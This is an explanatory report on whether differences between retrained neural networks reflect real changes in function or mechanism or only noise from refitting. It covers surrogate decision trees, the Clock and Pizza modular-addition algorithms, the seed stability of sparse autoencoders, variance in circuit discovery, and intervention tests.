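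A comparison of joint trees with separately fitted trees used 13 datasets, two pairs of models for each, and a maximum depth of six. Joint trees produced about 21 rules on average and separate trees about 337. Separate trees can produce many more rules because each tree can have 64 leaves, and the leaves of the two trees can overlap in many combinations. Precision, the share of predicted disagreements that were real, did not differ significantly. Recall, the share of real disagreements that the rules found, was about 23% lower with joint trees.

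These averages hide large differences between pairs of models. The table shows three of them.

| Models and data | Disagreement | Separate trees: precision, recall, rules | Joint tree: precision, recall, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network and boosted trees, adult income | 20% | 96%, 88%, 70 | 96%, 88%, 18 |
| Boosted trees and random forest, home-equity loans | 17% | 30%, 19%, 234 | 25%, 6%, 15 |
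| Neural network and random forest, waveforms | 11% | 17%, 32%, 725 | 10%, 2%, 9 |

On the income data, the joint tree performed no worse and needed a quarter as many rules. On the waveform data it was useless, because its precision was 10% and picking inputs at random would give about 11%, the share on which the models disagree. The second and third pairs had the most similar accuracy on their datasets, which makes them closer to the lender's situation. None of the three pairs consists of two networks that differ only in their seed.

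The main danger with a joint tree is missing real disagreements, either because they lie below its maximum depth or because a shared split suits neither network well. It can also report disagreements where the surrogates differ but the networks don't. Haldar and colleagues' refinement, which splits the leaves in the reported regions once more, raised precision by about 11% on average but lowered recall by about 15%. Since the method is designed to share splits, the lender can't use a shared root as evidence that trees fitted separately to the networks would have had the same root.

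### Fitting a tree to the disagreements

A third approach models the disagreement between the two networks instead of imitating either one. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) labels each input 1 if two models disagree about it and 0 if they agree, then fits an ordinary decision tree to these labels. The method, DeltaXplainer, uses the training inputs of both models and turns every leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule. The lender controls the number of rules by setting the minimum share of inputs per leaf.

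The method never fits a separate tree to each network, so near-ties between income and debt in those trees no longer matter. Whether it finds anything depends on where the networks disagree. Rida and colleagues trained a random forest on part of a dataset, altered the remaining data, and trained a second forest on both parts together. They tried three kinds of alteration. The table gives the results for electricity-price data when each leaf had to contain at least 1% of the inputs.

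| Change in the new data | Precision | Recall | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random noise | 52% | 25% | 2 |
| Shuffled values | 57% | 51% | 30 |
| Large fixed shift | 86% | 82% | 7.5 |

The fixed shift produced disagreements in a few compact regions, which are easy for a tree to isolate. Noise produced fewer, more scattered disagreements. When each leaf had to contain at least 10% of the inputs, the method found no rules for the noise. On one artificial dataset, it found none even when the minimum was 1%.

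A leaf normally predicts disagreement only if the networks disagree on most of its inputs. If two networks disagree on 4% of applicants and every leaf must contain at least 10%, they can disagree on at most 40% of the applicants in any leaf, so no leaf would predict disagreement. An empty list of rules therefore doesn't mean that the networks are the same. Neither does high accuracy, because a tree that never predicts disagreement would be 96% accurate here. To find scattered differences, the lender could instead report the leaves where disagreement is, say, three times the average.

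Retraining with a new seed probably looks more like the noise than the fixed shift. Haldar and colleagues also tried fitting a tree directly to disagreements. Their joint trees' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 90% higher on average, but a few pairs for which the direct tree scored close to zero dominate that average. The median improvement, calculated from their rounded scores, is only about 6%, and the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The direct trees had fewer rules, 10.5 on average against 16 for the joint trees. But a rule such as "the networks disagree when debt is between 9,000 and 11,000" doesn't show what either network decides or how the rule fits into the rest of that network's behaviour.

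*VERBA* (2025) gives a language model a sample of inputs with the outputs of the two models being compared, and asks it to describe where their decisions differ, including numerical ranges.

Whichever method the lender uses, it can check the resulting rules without another surrogate. For each rule, it generates 1,000 new applicants who satisfy the rule, runs both networks on them, and counts the disagreements. If the rule came from fitting noise, the networks will usually disagree on these applicants no more often than on applicants overall. The lender should also count the disagreements among applicants whom none of the rules cover. If the networks disagree on 6% of all applicants and the rules cover only a third of these cases, most of the change in the function is still unexplained.

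## When is a changed surrogate evidence of a changed mechanism?

Once the lender has ruled out fitting noise and measured how often its networks disagree, it knows about their function but not the mechanism behind it. Either the function or the mechanism can change without the other, so there are four cases.

| Function | Mechanism | Example | Trees after many refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The same hidden units, in a different order | Same |
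| Same | Different | One network compares debt with income in a single unit, the other in separate units | Same |
| Different | Same | Both networks compare debt with income, but with different cutoffs | May differ |
| Different | Different | One network compares debt with income, the other relies on repayment history | May differ |

If the lender's trees really have changed, so has the function, but a new cutoff could have caused that as easily as a new mechanism. Unchanged trees don't rule out a new mechanism either, as two very small networks can show.

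Let $x$ be an applicant's income and $y$ the applicant's debt. Suppose network 1 has one hidden unit, $\max(0, x-y)$, and approves an applicant when its output is positive. Network 2 has two hidden units, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,y)$, and approves an applicant when the first is larger than the second. If income and debt are never negative, both networks approve exactly the applicants whose income exceeds their debt. With the same fitting seed, the lender would get the same tree for both networks, however many pseudo-samples it drew.

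Take an applicant with no income who has overpaid a credit card by 500, so that $y = -0.5$. The unit in network 1 outputs 0.5 and the network approves the applicant, while both units in network 2 output 0 and the network refuses. If the lender's generator never produces negative debts, no surrogate fitted to its pseudo-samples can reveal this difference, although a stress test might.

The two networks also match only in their decisions. The lender could instead fit trees to scores, using the unit's output for network 1 and the difference between the two units' outputs for network 2. When debt exceeds income, network 1 scores every applicant 0, while network 2's score keeps falling as debt rises. So whether two networks have "the same function" depends on the kind of output and the range of inputs.

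### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to do modular addition. The task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can test every possible input, and nothing lies outside the pseudo-sample's range. Two types of network reached perfect accuracy, apparently by different methods.

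Both types place each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. In the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, much as we add hours on a clock face. This requires it to multiply coordinates, for example in $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. It then scores every possible answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the sum:

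$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c).$$

In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. It needs only absolute values for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The scores are approximately

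$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of $k$, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

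A tree fitted to these networks' answers would be the same for a Clock and a Pizza, even if the pseudo-sample contained all 3,481 pairs. A tree fitted to the score of the correct answer could differ, because only the Pizza's score should depend on $a-b$. But that would be a difference in the networks' input-output functions, and many mechanisms could produce it.

Zhong and colleagues got the two algorithms mainly by changing the architecture. The Pizza was more common when they weakened the attention mechanism, which lets a transformer weigh some parts of its input more than others, and the Clock was more common at full strength. The lender changes only the seed, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) has a closer example, from transformers trained on nested brackets. One extra seed produced a network with comparable accuracy on distant brackets,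 but its specialised attention was in layer 0 instead of layer 1. Comparable accuracy doesn't mean identical outputs, so the function may have changed slightly as well.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 fits both.

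McCracken and colleagues found that neurons do something similar. Each neuron is active for a group of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies $k$ are active for different groups. The correct answer gets the highest total because it is the one the groups share. This description fitted transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. McCracken and colleagues accept that the underlying circuits can differ greatly, just as one programmer might implement a search algorithm with a linked list and another with a queue.

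Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the groups they examined arranged the inputs in a flat disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance.

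They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers made each neuron most active. They compared architectures by the distance between their distributions of these pairs, which is zero only if the distributions match. This distance was 0.024 between the supposed Clock and Pizza architectures, and 0.097 and 0.124 between each of these and a network without attention that adds the two points directly. Even the 0.024 distance was statistically significant, but it is small.

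This is strong evidence that the two types of network start the computation in the same way, but weaker evidence that they finish it in the same way. Zhong and colleagues measured how similarly a network's scores respond to small changes in the two inputs' positions. The similarity was 99% for their Pizza network and 33% for their Clock network, and a shared disc in the first layer does not remove that difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also note that they studied only modular addition.

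Much of the disagreement is about the level at which a mechanism is described. The lender's two small networks have the same mechanism if "mechanism" means comparing debt with income, but different mechanisms if it means the units that do the comparing. The lender should choose the level before inspecting the networks, or it could defend either conclusion with the same evidence.

### Refitting a sparse autoencoder

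Methods that look inside a network often have fitting variance too, because they rely on fitted models of their own. In a large network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the large network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. For an activity vector $h$, it calculates

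$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ contains the strength of each feature, and $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. The autoencoder is in effect another surrogate, fitted to the network's activity instead of its outputs.

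Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the result depends on the autoencoder's own seed. They fitted autoencoders with about 131,000 features to one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They counted two features as shared if the best one-to-one matchings by encoder weights and by decoder weights both paired them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared.

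The network never changed in these experiments, so all of the disagreement was fitting variance. If a researcher fitted one autoencoder before retraining Llama and another after, and 70% of the features differed, that difference would be no larger than refitting alone produces.

Agreement between autoencoders fell with their size and rose with longer training. An older design that penalises the total strength of the features was more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one, and some of these were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a network's activity but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

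The missing features may not be random noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted 96 autoencoders to one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every autoencoder or almost none. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same subspace, or set of directions, each time.

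For example, we can describe any position on a tabletop with two perpendicular axes, and turning the axes doesn't change the tabletop. If the network's activity doesn't favour one pair of axes, each autoencoder may settle on a different pair. Similarly, when income and debt tie exactly at the root of a tree, the choice between them varies although the function stays the same.

Comparing networks by subspaces could therefore work better than matching single features. But the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the maximum, and subspaces that large overlap a great deal by chance. The unstable features also mattered less individually. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction, removing stable ones worsened GPT-2's next-word predictions more, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity.

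*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that many overall scores for autoencoders, which don't require matching features, are noisy too. Chanin trained four variants of one autoencoder design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each, and scored each autoencoder at nine points in training. The table divides the variance of five of the 34 scores among the variant, the autoencoder's seed and the point in training.

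| Score | Variant | Seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Classifying text with one feature, 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Removing a false association, 20 features | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Classifying text with one feature, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| Changing a chosen attribute (RAVEL cause) | 2% | 17% | 81% |

The variant's share is above zero even when the variants don't differ, because the averages still contain noise, as with the lender's network means. Chanin simulated this and found that chance would produce a share above 20% less than once in 1,000 trials, and one above 5% about 21% of the time. Only seven of the 34 scores had a share above 20%. The two text-classification scores suggest that using more datasets helps, since the one with 113 datasets depended much less on the seed. However, its classifiers were also fitted differently,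 so the number of datasets may not explain the whole improvement.

### Refitting a circuit

Another way to study a mechanism is to look for a circuit, the set of internal connections that carries out a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To score a connection $e$, the researcher runs the network on a prompt $x$ but replaces the signal on that connection with the signal from an altered prompt $x'$:

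$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$

Here $M_e$ is the signal on the connection and $Y$ measures the network's output. The researcher averages the score over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects. A small error in the average can move a connection across the cutoff, just as a small error can change a split in a tree.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the network stays the same. They used three small language models and three tasks, resampled the prompts 100 times, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared the results with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561, a level at which two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

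Changing the method could have an even larger effect. On one task, a different averaging method and a different way of replacing signals gave a circuit whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. The individual scores were already noisy. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation between prompts was about half the mean, and with a faster approximation it was often larger than the mean.

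New sets of prompts gave a Jaccard index of 0.790, considerably higher than the 0.561 from resampling. This is odd, since new prompts should normally cause at least as much variation as resampled ones if the sets are equally large. The resampling figure may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change with fresh data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8.

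They also distinguish two reasons for instability. With too few prompts, the scores are noisy, and more prompts would help. But several different circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, and then more prompts would not remove the instability.

A better method can reduce the noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves a standard approximation that changes the prompt in small steps and adds up the effects. The new version weights each step by how much the signal moved, instead of weighting all steps equally. When new prompts were drawn, its circuits were usually at least as stable as the standard version's, and they reproduced the network's behaviour about as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between circuits found with 40 different seeds in an image classifier. A more stable method can detect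 smaller differences between networks, although the circuits it finds aren't necessarily the right ones.

Wu and colleagues also found variation that a better estimate cannot remove, because one network may use different circuits for different wordings of the same task. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap. A researcher who used one template before retraining and another afterwards could find two unrelated circuits even if retraining had not changed the network. The researcher needs to use the same prompts for both networks, for the same reason that the lender has to keep its generator fixed.

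One way to deal with unstable circuits is to compare only the connections that recur. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in five conditions and repeated the search three times. In the three models it reports, 60% to 82% of the connections shared by all five conditions appeared in every repetition, compared with about 1% of those specific to one condition. This contrast is less surprising than it looks, because connections already found in five searches were likely to be found again. The better evidence is that the shared connections alone reproduced much of the full circuit's behaviour, assigning the correct answer 72% to 107% of the probability that the full circuit did.

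### Differences beyond refitting

The lender needs two results to claim that the mechanism has changed. First, differences between the networks must exceed differences between refits to one network under the same internal method. Second, interventions on the components that supposedly changed must have the predicted effects.

The lender can check the differences with the $B - W$ comparison it used for whole trees, replacing the trees with autoencoders or circuits. Suppose two autoencoders for network 1 share 42% of their features on average. If an autoencoder for network 1 and one for network 2 share 41%, there is no sign of a changed mechanism. If they share 15%, the networks probably differ in something the autoencoders pick up.

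The baseline has to come from refitting the surrogate, as in the null control with two copies of one network, because comparing a fit with itself always gives perfect agreement. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), comparing an autoencoder with itself gave a similarity of 1, while autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of the same model averaged only 0.376.

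Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made almost exactly the comparison the lender needs. They fitted autoencoders to Pythia 160M and, for each feature, looked for the best match in three other sets of autoencoders. They matched features by how closely their activity correlated over a million tokens (words or parts of words).

| Other autoencoders fitted to | Average best correlation |
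|---|---|
| The same network | 0.81 |
| Pythia retrained with a new seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba, a different architecture | 0.74 |

Refitting alone accounts for 0.19 of the 0.24 gap between 0.76 and 1, and retraining adds only 0.05. Without the result for the same network, a researcher might have attributed the whole gap to retraining. Wang and colleagues compared only one retrained Pythia with the original, so other seeds could differ more or less. The result for Mamba may also be slightly too favourable, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match.

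Matching by activity also avoids a problem that arises because separately trained networks, unlike refits to one network, may use different coordinates. Based on a tiny transformer and Pythia 70M, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks with different seeds learn the same features in rotated directions. If the lender compared feature directions without first aligning the networks, the networks would look different even if one were just a rotated version of the other.

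Sharing a fitting seed can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) fitted autoencoders to language models before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Autoencoders fitted to the same model with different seeds matched on 1.1% to 3.9% of features, while those fitted to the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50% to 80%. The paper describes this as 18 to 29 times the variation from seeds.

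But a model can't resemble its pruned version more than it resembles itself. The comparisons between models used seed 0 as the reference, so the autoencoders probably matched so well because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers and used the same seed for every autoencoder. If the lender uses the same seed for both networks, the right baseline is an exact rerun on one network, which should match 100%. If it uses different seeds, the baseline is the 1.1% to 3.9%.

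Some internal comparisons need no fitted model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set the weight each token gives to the others. Researchers can read these weights directly from the network, so there is no refitting variance for a fixed set of prompts. They trained up to 50 networks per architecture with different seeds and matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of every other network.

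In one eight-layer architecture, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and training with weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made the heads more alike. Refitting noise can't explain these differences. But attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads also have a similarity above zero, and 0.70 may reflect less agreement than it seems to. Attention weights also show where a head gets its information but not what it does with it.

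That is one reason to intervene as well. Another is that people easily see meaning in features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders fitted to untrained transformers with random weights still produced features with plausible explanations.

The experiments of Zhong and colleagues are a good example to follow because the two algorithms should produce different results. They kept one circle in a network's representation of the numbers and removed the others. A network using the Pizza algorithm should then fail at particular values of $a-b$, while $a-b$ should make no difference to one using the Clock algorithm. The supposed Pizza network's accuracy did fall to zero at particular values, and the supposed Clock network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret the networks differently, but any interpretation has to be consistent with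 this result.

Suppose the lender suspects that one hidden unit in network 2 now carries information about debt. It could predict that holding the unit at its average output will make the network approve more applicants with high debt, with little change for the rest, and then test this. As a control, the lender should also hold other units that are about equally active at their average outputs, along with the most similar unit in network 1. It should test many applicants, since Méloux and colleagues found that the effect of a single connection can vary widely between inputs.

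If the prediction fails, the unit may still matter. As Bali and colleagues point out, transformers can contain backup circuits that become active only when the main circuit is damaged, so the lender may have to disable several units at once to change the decisions.
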